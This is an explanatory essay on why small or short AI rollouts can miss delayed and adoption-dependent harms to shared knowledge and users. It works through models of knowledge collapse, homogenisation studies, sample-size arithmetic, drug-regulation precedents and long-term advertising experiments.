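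Beliefs are sometimes easier to judge than tastes because there may be a fact to check them against. A chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief has done them good, and the longer the change lasts, the better. Political and moral opinions often can't be checked this way, so the developer has to decide, as with tastes, whether the earlier or the later view should count.

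## Which effects on shared knowledge cannot appear in a small rollout?

The harms discussed so far fall on the person using the AI, so a developer who watched a small group for long enough would eventually see them. Some harms to shared knowledge depend on how much of the population uses the system. A small rollout causes almost none of this harm, so watching it for longer wouldn't reveal the problem.

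### Harm that grows with the square of adoption

Suppose a town has a question-and-answer website. Two residents know the answer to each question, and either will post it if they still visit the site. Residents who get a chatbot stop visiting, so a question goes unanswered only if both experts have switched. If a randomly chosen share p of residents have the chatbot, the share of questions that goes unanswered is

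p × p = p²

At full adoption, every question goes unanswered. A 1% stage leaves one question in 10,000 unanswered, whether it lasts a week or ten years. A developer who assumed that harm rises in proportion to the number of users would multiply by 100 and predict that 1% of questions would go unanswered after full release. If three residents knew each answer instead of two, the 1% stage would leave only one question in a million unanswered.

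A larger sample, which would help with a rare fault, only gives a more precise estimate of what happens at 1%.

A new product usually enters a market where people already use similar ones. If 60% of residents already use rival chatbots, 36% of questions go unanswered. If another 1% of residents start using chatbots, that share rises to 37.21%, an increase 121 times as large as the one caused by the first 1% of residents to adopt them. The harm therefore depends on total use of similar systems, which no single developer's exposure cap controls.

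However, the developer can measure the cause of the harm before the harm occurs, because residents in the 1% stage stop posting answers as soon as they get the chatbot. Predicting the effect of full release from that drop in posts requires a model of how the website works.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguish tests of an AI system, tests of people using it, and tests of its effects on wider systems such as society or the economy. They warn that some effects may emerge only at large scale. Few of the available evaluations they catalogued in October 2023 dealt with wider systems.

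### Interference between users

A randomised rollout compares people who have the AI with people who don't. The comparison works only if one person's access doesn't affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference.

Suppose each resident of the town starts with 10 points of well-being and the chatbot gives each user 3 more. Everyone also loses 5 points times the share of questions that go unanswered. Chatbot users lose as much as the others because the chatbot gets its local facts from the website.

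| Share with the chatbot | Residents with it | Residents without it | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 12.9995 | 9.9995 | 10.03 |
| 30% | 12.55 | 9.55 | 10.45 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 8 | – | 8 |

At every stage with a comparison group, residents with the chatbot are 3 points better off than those without it, yet full adoption leaves the town 2 points worse off than before the launch. The town's average rises until 30% of residents have the chatbot, so comparing the town with its own past would not give an early warning either. No resident has a reason to give the chatbot up, because anyone who did would lose 3 points and barely help the website.

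Economists have built more realistic models with a similar outcome. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes one in which people choose between making an effort themselves and using AI, which becomes less beneficial as more people use it. Welfare in that model can fall below its pre-AI level.

### Does AI make writing and ideas more alike?

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers with access to up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness,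 which included how publishable they seemed. The gains were largest for the least creative writers.

The AI-assisted stories were also more like one another. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points among writers offered one idea and by 0.72 among those offered five. The change is modest, about a tenth of the range among unaided stories.

Doshi and Hauser could detect convergence with only about a hundred writers per group because they compared AI-assisted stories with each other, as if everyone wrote with AI. If 1% of a country's writers had the AI, it would have assisted both stories in only one of every 10,000 pairs, and readers would not notice the convergence. A developer can therefore get early evidence of convergence, but only by comparing users' work with each other's, because rating each story separately would show an improvement.

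Later research partly supports the finding. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes two other controlled studies, in which writing with AI made different people's essays more alike and brainstorming with AI made groups' ideas converge. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports on a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. This difference can't be seen in a single essay, and it grows as more essays are added. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), varying the prompts and settings doesn't remove the difference. But many of these studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, so they can't show how much convergence to expect when people write with AI help.

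Researchers also disagree about what converges. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites Sourati and others' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. If that holds generally, the loss to shared knowledge is much smaller than the loss of variety in prose.

The results also depend on how similarity is measured. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, and measured how closely those lists aligned. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that such scores are sensitive to text length. Doshi and Hauser's stories all had eight sentences, which should limit the problem, though sentences vary in length.

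Researchers can also simulate full adoption without releasing anything. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. The traces were weaker in abstracts written after large language models arrived than in earlier ones. When the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract, the traces weakened by more than that. The researchers treat this as an upper bound, because most authors don't have a model rewrite everything. A developer could run a similar test before launch, but it would miss any reaction by writers, such as trying harder to stand out.

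Field evidence about ideas is harder to interpret. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research by Hao and others in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covered fewer topics. The most productive scientists may have adopted AI first, so the individual gain is probably overstated. The range of topics may have narrowed for other reasons, such as funding.

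Some papers suggest that people who rely on the same model do not always make the same choices. The full title of *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the agents it studied as "methodologically diverse", and *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that a well-designed division of work between people and AI can avoid the loss of creative diversity. Convergence may therefore depend on the product, which is a good reason to test for it before release.

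### Who would keep public knowledge up to date?

Economists have modelled the worry behind the town website example in more detail. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. When people learn to solve their own problems, they also add to general knowledge. For example, an engineer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers. An AI system that fixes the bug saves the engineer the effort, but then nobody posts the solution.

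General knowledge goes out of date, so people must keep learning to maintain it. They also gain more from learning when there is more general knowledge to build on. In the model, together these create a tipping point: people keep learning and knowledge sustains itself if there is enough of it, but below a certain level, learning and knowledge decline together. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI can push a community below the tipping point.

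A small rollout can't show whether a whole community will cross that point. It could show how much users cut back on their own learning and public contributions, which the argument depends on. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises the model for not measuring this response. It also objects to the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. The Stone Center's summary does consider AI that adds to public knowledge, but concludes that this knowledge will still erode unless the effect is very strong.

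The summary cites declining activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence but gives no figures. A fall in posts would be harmless if the missing questions already had answers on the site, and other trends could also reduce participation. A more informative measure would be the number of new problems that never receive a public solution.

Even if the model is right, gradual release would not remove the danger, because the harm depends on how many people eventually rely on the AI and how accurate it is. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a moratorium until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes deliberately imprecise AI as mostly infeasible, politically and commercially, and favors investing in the institutions that collect and check human knowledge.

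### Can models and users lock in each other's beliefs?

A conversation with a chatbot can change one person's opinion within minutes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the developer then trains the next model on what users say. The new model learns an opinion the earlier one helped to create, and users take its agreement as independent confirmation.

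In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's view, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. If the AI becomes one unit more confident, each person gains λ₂ units of confidence. The AI then learns from all of them and gains a further

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows with each round until it swamps new evidence, and the group becomes confident of something false.

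Suppose both weights are 0.01. With 5,000 users the product is 0.5, so a pilot of that size would be safe. With 20,000 users it is 2, and the same system would lock in a false belief. But this result assumes that the AI gives each person the same weight regardless of the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI's trust in each person fell in inverse proportion to the number of users, the product would hardly change and the size of the rollout would stop mattering. The model shows only that a threshold in the number of users is possible.

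The researchers also simulated the process with 100 AI agents playing people and another playing a trusted authority. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority repeatedly summarised the group's views and sent the summary back to them. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts, so the simulation can't show how likely people are to converge in this way.

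The field data are mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT, held through another website over roughly a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could examine. Among the heaviest users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and both used secondary measures.

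Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. The data record what people typed, not what they believed, so a change in how people used the site could also explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. A small trial could test whether a new model narrows what its users say. It would reveal much less about how what users say affects the next model, because the trial group would supply only a tiny part of its training data.

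### Peterson's simulation of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a different process, in which people neglect rare knowledge because common knowledge has become easier to get. In the simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose whether to learn from the full range of knowledge, from an AI source that is easier to use but omits anything far from the average, or not at all. Their most recent contributions form public knowledge, which each new generation assumes is all there is to know.

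Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if the AI is no cheaper, 0.22 if it costs 20% less, and 0.40 if it costs half as much. Without new generations, people still lose some rare knowledge, but the loss stops growing. AI systems that summarise each other's work could go through these generations much faster than humans.

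The default settings are pessimistic because the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the true distribution. If it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. People can also correct the problem, because knowledge that others neglect becomes more valuable. The faster they notice this, the less knowledge is lost.

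Developers can measure how much a model omits before releasing it. Peterson asked two small models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and sign languages only once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Comparing one language with many exaggerates the omission, but a developer could run better tests of the same kind.

The title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that a variety of models is another safeguard. If so, the risk depends on how many people rely on the same or similar models, as well as on how many use AI at all.

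### What experts said about staged deployment

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports a 2024 survey in which 76 of 303 invited experts assessed 27 safety measures. Several respondents thought releasing powerful models in stages would reveal real-world problems early. Others objected that it might miss risks that emerge only at larger scales or with more diverse users, in which case a successful small stage would give false assurance.

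The researchers told participants to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen, so the objection about scale applies even to a well-run rollout. Staged deployment was not among the eight measures the researchers chose as priorities. Their summary of the comments doesn't include the number of experts who shared the objection about scale. Only 8% of respondents came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what people who run rollouts think.

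Several experts also proposed A/B tests of models in active use, like those that social media companies run on recommender systems. Interference would affect these tests too, because they compare randomly chosen users.

### Releasing to whole regions or institutions

A developer could reveal the problem by releasing the system to everyone in one place instead of to the same number of scattered individuals. Suppose a country has 100 equal-sized towns, each with its own question-and-answer website. If the developer gives the chatbot to 1% of residents in every town, one question in 10,000 goes unanswered on each website. If the developer gives it to everyone in one town, every question on that town's website goes unanswered.

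Analysts would then have to compare whole towns or schools, which makes the effective sample much smaller. Suppose ten schools with 1,000 pupils each take part, and pupils at the same school resemble each other slightly, with a correlation of 0.05. For estimating an average score, the 10,000 pupils provide about as much information as

10,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 196

independent pupils. For the variety of ideas within a school, there would be only ten observations.

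Help from outside can also hide the harm. Suppose two experts could answer each of a town's questions, and half of these experts live elsewhere. Even if everyone in the town has the chatbot, a question goes unanswered only when both of its experts are local, which happens a quarter of the time. Once the release reached every town, all the questions would go unanswered. According to the Stone Center's summary, better-connected communities face a lower risk of knowledge collapse, so a well-connected pilot region could look safe because the rest of the world was still contributing.

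A regional rollout reveals little about how a chatbot affects a worldwide site. If a town supplies 1% of the site's contributors, giving the chatbot to the whole town affects the site about as much as giving it to 1% of contributors everywhere. A country with its own language would be a better place to test because it has its own reference works and forums, although many of its readers may also use English ones.

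Effects can also spread beyond the regions that have the release. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, even though its substance came from the model. Readers in regions without the release could absorb the same list, and developers could train other models on it. *RAG Collapse* notes that writers who rely on Google's top results already cause some convergence of this kind, so analysts would need measurements from before the release for comparison.

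The most suitable unit differs from one harm to another:

| Possible harm | What scattered users could reveal | Unit for a fuller test | How effects could cross its border |
|---|---|---|---|
| More similar writing and ideas | Whether users' work converges | A school or workplace | People elsewhere copy published work |
| Fewer public answers | Whether users contribute less | A language community | Outsiders contribute, and residents use foreign sites |
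| Models and users reinforcing beliefs | Whether users adopt the model's views | A region with a model trained on its own users | Training data and news come from elsewhere |
| Loss of rare knowledge | Whether users stop seeking it out | A fairly isolated community, over a long period | Books and experts elsewhere preserve it |

Schools are probably the easiest place to start. A school can give every pupil the same writing assistant and compare the range of ideas in their essays with the range at similar schools that don't use it. Even there, pupils read the same websites as everyone else, and some at the comparison schools will use other chatbots at home.

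## How long would a rollout gate have to wait?

Whether a developer releases a system to scattered users or to a whole school, somebody has to decide how long to watch before expanding the release. A gate that is meant to catch delayed harm needs R weeks to collect enough people or test results, on top of the latency, L, and the detection lag, D. The shortest useful wait is therefore

R + L + D

Scale mostly affects R. A large chatbot company can switch on a new version for a million people overnight, while a group of hospitals may need months to collect a thousand suitable examinations. If a harm has a 12-week latency, both must still wait at least 12 weeks for it to appear.

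### How many cases tell harm from noise?

Suppose a gate should catch a fall as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, where doctors' unassisted detection rate went from 28.4% to 22.4%. The analysts first have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. They usually accept an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. With those choices, each group needs about

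7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

examinations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 unassisted examinations in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small harms need far more data. A fall half as large would take about 3,400.

These figures apply only if every examination is independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar. If the two groups consist of different doctors who each do 50 examinations, and results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.02, the required number roughly doubles. Each group would then need 820 × (1 + 49 × 0.02), or about 1,620 examinations, by 33 doctors. Comparing the same doctors before and after would require fewer examinations, because lasting differences in skill between doctors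 cancel out, but anything else that changed between the two periods could distort the result.

If the hospitals can supply 100 unassisted examinations a week for each group, the gate can open after about 32 weeks. Doctors use the AI for 12 weeks, the hospitals collect examinations for about 16 weeks, and analysts study the results for 4 weeks.

When a harm builds up gradually, a developer with many users can detect it sooner by measuring more people. If the rate falls steadily and is down six points by week 12, it is down three points by week 6 and one point by week 2. Detecting a one-point fall takes about 31,600 results per group, which is more than most hospitals could collect but easy for a popular app. However, a one-point difference that early may have other causes, such as people still getting used to the product, and recruiting more people doesn't remove those causes. A larger sample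 also doesn't allow an earlier test if nothing measurable happens before week 12.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

A pilot may record no cases of a rare harm. If each user has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if n users have no cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if 3,000 users have no cases, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

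Only people whom the developer has watched for the full latency count towards n. In the earlier example of a release that doubles every week, 8.2 million people have joined by the end of week 12, but only the first 1,000 have used the system for 12 weeks. If none of those 1,000 had come to harm, the developer could rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that analysts would recognise a case. That is reasonable for a rare form of liver failure but not for loneliness or dropping out of a course, which happen for many reasons. If 1% of people would suffer some outcome anyway and the AI raises this to 1.1%, the extra risk is again 1 in 1,000, but detecting it takes about 163,000 people in each group.

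### Twenty-one months of adverts

Some of the best evidence on how slowly people respond to a changed digital product comes from Pandora, an American music-streaming service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned people to hear more or fewer adverts and kept each person's assignment the same for 21 months. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six breaks an hour, averaging one, one and a half or two adverts per break. A control group of another 10% stayed on the usual schedule. Pandora couldn't always fill the slots, so the heaviest schedule came to about 5.0 adverts an hour and the lightest to 2.7.

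The differences between groups grew for a year and mostly settled only after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, people on the heaviest advert schedule listened 2.9% less than the control group, and people on the lightest listened 1.8% more. A 1% increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and by 0.07% at the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test lasting a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

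With a one-month gate, the company might have detected the effect and still approved the change. One extra advert an hour was an increase of about 28%, so the early estimate implies a loss of about 0.6% of listening, and the final one about 2%. A company willing to lose up to 1% would have approved the change after a month and learned a year later that the loss exceeded its limit.

The experiment had to be large as well as long to detect the effect. With a hundredth as many listeners (about 18,000 per group), the final gap of 4.6 points between the heaviest and lightest schedules would have been only 1.4 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

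Goli and colleagues suggest that people take time to notice a modest change in advertising and adjust their listening habits gradually. About 80% of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or quitting Pandora. A developer who measured only how long people listened on the days they used Pandora would have missed most of the decline.

But people heard the extra adverts throughout the experiment, so the effect in month 15 may reflect 15 months of irritation more than a delayed reaction to the first month. Listening to less music is also a minor harm. The study shows that habits can take over a year to settle after a small change. That is relevant to something like dependence on a chatbot, but the study doesn't show how long such dependence would take to develop.

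A later Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, changed the number of adverts for more than seven million people over 18 months. Listening again took more than a year to settle, but the number of people paying for the ad-free version settled in less than six months. Because one change can affect different outcomes at different speeds, the gate has to wait for the slowest outcome that matters.

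### Canaries and the release calendar

Spotify keeps a canary release at 1% of traffic or less for "a few hours to a day" and warns against using this stage to judge whether people will keep using the product (*What is a Canary Release?*). *AI Feature Soak Windows*, a post on the software blog tianpan.co, recommends a longer check for AI features, with one or two weeks of canary release followed by four to eight weeks of observation. The post offers little evidence for those numbers, and the observation period begins only after the feature has reached all users.

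AI companies also replace their models quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. From February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in 2026. A 16-week wait would span about two changes of leader, and the 12 to 15 months that Pandora's listeners needed would span seven to nine. (A company may keep a model in service long after it has lost the lead, so this is a measure of competitive pressure, not of how long people use each model.)

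### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators have had to set waiting times for decades. In 1994, regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a common standard, usually called ICH E1, which the US Food and Drug Administration published as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* lists it as the current version. The standard covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening.

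The guideline asks for fewer people as the follow-up gets longer:

| Exposure | Patients | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, including short trials | About 1,500 in total | With no cases at all, rates above about 1 in 500 are unlikely |
| 6 months | 300 to 600 | Delayed effects in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients |
| 12 months | At least 100 | With no serious cases, a one-year rate above 3% is unlikely |

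The 3% in the last row comes from the rule of three with n = 100. For the six-month group, an effect that affects one patient in 200 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once among 300 patients and a 95% chance among 600.

These numbers are based on a judgement that most side effects first occur within a few months, though the guideline notes that information on timing is incomplete. It recommends longer or larger studies if animal tests or related drugs give reason to expect late harm, and larger ones may also be needed if the benefit is small or only some patients will benefit. In the United States and Japan, companies must submit the 12-month data before approval, but in the European Union they may do so afterwards.

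An AI developer could easily exceed the patient numbers. The year of follow-up would be harder, but a small group could provide it by starting a year before everyone else. A hundred people would be enough to notice a common and dramatic harm, but far too few to detect the six-point fall in the colonoscopy example. Six months is acceptable for drugs because of the judgement that most harms appear in the first few months, and no body of evidence shows that this is true of AI.

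### Using incomplete follow-up

Cancer researchers face a harder version of the problem when they look for the highest tolerable dose of a new treatment. They traditionally judge each dose by side effects in the first treatment cycle, often 28 days. But *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites an analysis of 576 melanoma patients in which the median onset of side effects ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems. If doctors watched each patient for 15 weeks before treating the next, a trial could take many years.

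The time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, lets them carry on with partial results. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* credits it to Cheung and Chappell. A trial proceeds roughly as van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, explain:

1. The researchers choose an observation window, T, long enough for late side effects to appear. They also choose an acceptable risk, such as a serious side effect in 20% of patients, and make a first guess at the risk of each dose.
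2. They treat the first patients at a starting dose.
3. When a new patient arrives, they give each earlier patient a weight, w. Anyone who has had a serious side effect gets a weight of 1. Anyone who hasn't gets t/T, the share of the window completed so far.
4. They use the weighted results to update a curve that relates dose to risk. If the curve puts the risk at F for a patient's dose, a patient without a side effect enters the calculation as 1 − wF, and a patient with one enters as F.
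5. The new patient gets the dose with an estimated risk closest to the acceptable level (some trials require it to be below that level).
6. The researchers repeat steps 3 to 5 until the trial reaches its planned size or a safety rule stops it.

Suppose ten patients have had the same dose in a trial with a 24-week window. One has had a serious side effect, three have finished the window safely, and six are well after six weeks. Treating those six as safe gives a risk of 10%, and ignoring them gives 25%. Giving each of them a weight of one quarter, because they have completed a quarter of the window, gives a best-fitting estimate of about 19%.

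The time saved can be large. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024), a review of such trials, reconstructs a pancreatic cancer trial that took 75 weeks. Waiting for complete follow-up each time would have taken 162 weeks with the same number of patients.

A rollout gate could use the same weights to decide whether to expand a release, but they can make the release look safer than it is. The usual weight, t/T, assumes that harm is equally likely at any point in the window. Suppose the harm appears only in week 12, and 6,000 users have reached week 6 without a case. None of them could have shown the harm yet, but the method would count them as 3,000 safe users, and the rule of three would then seem to rule out any rate above 1 in 1,000.

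Researchers can adjust the weights if they know roughly when side effects occur. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial with a one-year window that gave half the weight to the first three months and half to the remaining nine. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial that gives patients a weight of 60% after 8 weeks, 80% after 12 and 100% only after a year. Radiotherapists can choose such weights from experience with similar treatments. But Yin and colleagues found that 35 of 61 TITE-CRM trials didn't report when the side effects occurred, so it is hard to check whether their weights were right. A developer facing a new kind of harm knows even less about its timing, so the cautious choice would be to give users no weight until they have completed the window.

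Van Werkhoven and colleagues also give a simple test for whether to pause, which transfers better to AI rollouts. They calculate the next dose twice, once as if every patient still under observation will have a serious side effect and once as if none will. If both calculations lead to the same dose, pausing gains nothing. A developer can run this test without knowing when harm appears, as long as the observation window is long enough. During a fast rollout most users are new, so the two answers will nearly always differ, which is a good reason to pause.

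### Stages spaced by latency

In the earlier example, harm appears after 12 weeks and analysts need another 4 to recognise it. If the developer can enrol each stage overnight, each stage must last at least 16 weeks. A release that doubles from 1% of users waits at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64% before it reaches everyone. Those seven waits take 112 weeks. Going from 1% to 10% to everyone takes two waits, or 32 weeks.

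| Wait at each stage | One pilot at 1%, then everyone | Tenfold steps from 1% | Doubling from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 7 days |
| 16 weeks | 16 weeks | 32 weeks | 112 weeks |
| 65 weeks (15 months, as on Pandora) | 65 weeks | 130 weeks | 455 weeks |

Doubling is a sensible habit when a wait costs a day, but at 65 weeks per stage it would take almost nine years.

Most of those extra waits would also reveal little. In a service with 10 million users, the 1% stage contains 100,000 people. If the system harms 5% of them, there will be 5,000 cases by the end of the first wait, and the developer doesn't need six more waits to find them. Later stages help only with harms that are very rare or that depend on how many people use the system. If only the system can cause a harm and no cases appear in the first stage, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 33,000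 for the harm's rate. Doubling the size of the stage lowers that limit to about 1 in 67,000, and making it ten times larger lowers the limit to about 1 in 333,000.

Larger steps put more people at risk when the fault does depend on scale. Suppose the loss of public answers became noticeable only when half of a community used a chatbot. The doubling plan would find the problem at 64%, and the tenfold plan only after everyone had the system. A long first stage followed by a few large steps therefore seems best for harm to individual users. The developer could add stages near full adoption if there were a specific reason to expect a threshold there.

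### What the wait costs

While the gate is closed, most people go without whatever good the system does. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability μ that the system permanently harms a share q of its users, and that a small pilot lasting W weeks would certainly reveal this. Without the pilot, everyone would get the system before anyone saw the harm. Waiting costs each person W weeks of benefit and spares them a risk of μq, so it is worthwhile if a case of harm is worse than losing

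W ÷ (μq)

weeks of benefit. With a 16-week wait, a 20% chance of a fault and harm to 5% of users, the answer is 1,600 weeks, or about 31 years. Waiting would be hard to justify for a mild loss of skill if the product were very useful.

For an update, though, people already have the old version, so they miss only the improvement while they wait. If the new version is 2% more valuable, 1,600 weeks of the improvement are worth the same as 32 weeks of using the old version, which makes the standard much easier to meet. But an update may also be less likely than a new product to introduce a serious harm, which would raise the standard again.

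People held back from a staged rollout may use a rival's product instead of waiting. If 60% of them use one with the same fault, the pilot protects only the other 40%, and the careful company loses customers. Drug companies have less of this problem because every company that wants to sell a drug for long-term use faces similar requirements. The commercial cost of waiting alone is a strong argument for applying any waiting period to the whole AI industry.

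A long wait can also produce results about a version that nobody uses any more. How much this matters depends on the harm. If students learn less because a chatbot gives them finished answers, a newer chatbot that does the same will probably have a similar effect. But a finding about one model's unusually warm manner may not apply to its successor. Pandora avoided much of this problem by testing the number of adverts, which it could hold steady while other parts of the service changed. An AI developer could likewise test a lasting feature, such as memory between conversations, for a year while updating the model for everyone.

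### Does learning about harm require faster adoption?

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that waiting can delay the discovery of harm. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the second period equals the share of adoption in the first, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

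For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected result is 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt. Now suppose the planner can reverse course, and values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Full adoption loses 0.4 at first, but it then has a 65% chance of proving safe and earning 1, which is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The total is about +0.19, so adopting is better than waiting. With these numbers, adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% if the planner couldn't learn. (The manuscript's general formula gives a higher limit because of what appears to be a sign error. The 39% follows from its own payoffs.)

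Delayed harm weakens this argument because the model assumes that the evidence arrives within one period. If it took two periods, the planner would lose 0.4 in each before learning anything. Over three periods, full adoption would then be worth −0.4 − 0.36 + 0.53, or about −0.23, compared with +0.71 if the evidence arrived after one. Hearing of no damage is a reason for more confidence only once the latency has passed, but Gans assumes that it always is.

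The argument's other weak point is that it ties learning to the scale of adoption. Many harms to individuals would show up in a group of a few thousand people. If adoption by 1% of users revealed the truth just as reliably, learning would still require real use, but the planner would lose only 0.004 in the first period, and the total would rise from 0.19 to 0.58. Gans's argument is much stronger for harms that appear only when most of society uses AI, and he makes this point himself when he warns that laboratory tests can miss such effects.

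Gans contrasts his model with one by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which people learn about harm over time whether or not anyone adopts AI. That assumption favours delay if adoption is hard to reverse. In Gans's model, irreversible adoption makes an optimistic planner more cautious, but a pessimistic one may still adopt a little to learn. Committed harm has much the same effect as irreversibility, because withdrawing the system doesn't prevent the harm.

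### Follow-up that matches the product's claims

Under a proposal from October 2026, the waiting time would vary by product. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) say providers should state which groups of people they studied, in which configuration of the system, and for how long. A company that sells a chatbot as a companion or regular personal adviser would need evidence about sustained use, while one that sells a tool for a single isolated task would need much less evidence.

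Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that long studies are expensive and may delay useful systems. They reply that the evidence should be proportionate to what the product claims to do and how it might plausibly cause harm, and that companies can test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops. They don't ask for proof before release that a product causes no long-term harm.

This seems a sensible way to avoid holding back a spelling checker as long as an AI companion, but the proposal sets no minimum number of weeks or users. It also gives companies a reason to claim less, because a provider could skip the longer study by describing its chatbot as a general assistant, even if many people talked to it every night for company. Regulators could prevent this by basing the follow-up on how people actually use the product. ICH E1 sets a precedent by covering drugs that people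 take for more than six months, including those they take only now and then.

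## Can early measurements or held-back users reveal late harm?

Holding back a release for a year to check for late harm is expensive, so companies look for early measurements that predict the later result. Some also keep a few users off a product, or off a change to it, so that they can compare them with other users years later. Google's search-advertising team has done some of the most detailed work on early measurement. Showing more adverts brings in more money at once, but people who see many poor adverts gradually stop clicking on them. The team wanted to predict the size of that decline early enough to act on it.

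### How Google separated habits from first reactions

Running an ordinary test for longer did not solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The change in people's habits is small, while the immediate effect of a new advert layout varies with the season and with other updates to the site. Over several months, that variation can hide the change in habits. Google's solution was to add a "post-period" to the test:

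1. For a while, two groups see the same adverts, which confirms that they behave alike.
2. For several months, the test group sees the changed adverts while the control group carries on as before. Google recognises each browser by its cookie, a small identifying file, so the groups stay fixed.
3. Both groups then see the same adverts again. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what the test group saw earlier.

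This method gives no result until the months of treatment are over. To follow the change as it happens, Google added another group. Each morning it draws a new set of browsers at random from a large pool that otherwise sees the usual adverts, and shows them the changed version for that day only. These one-day users see the same adverts as the long-term test group, so the two groups differ only in what they saw before that day.

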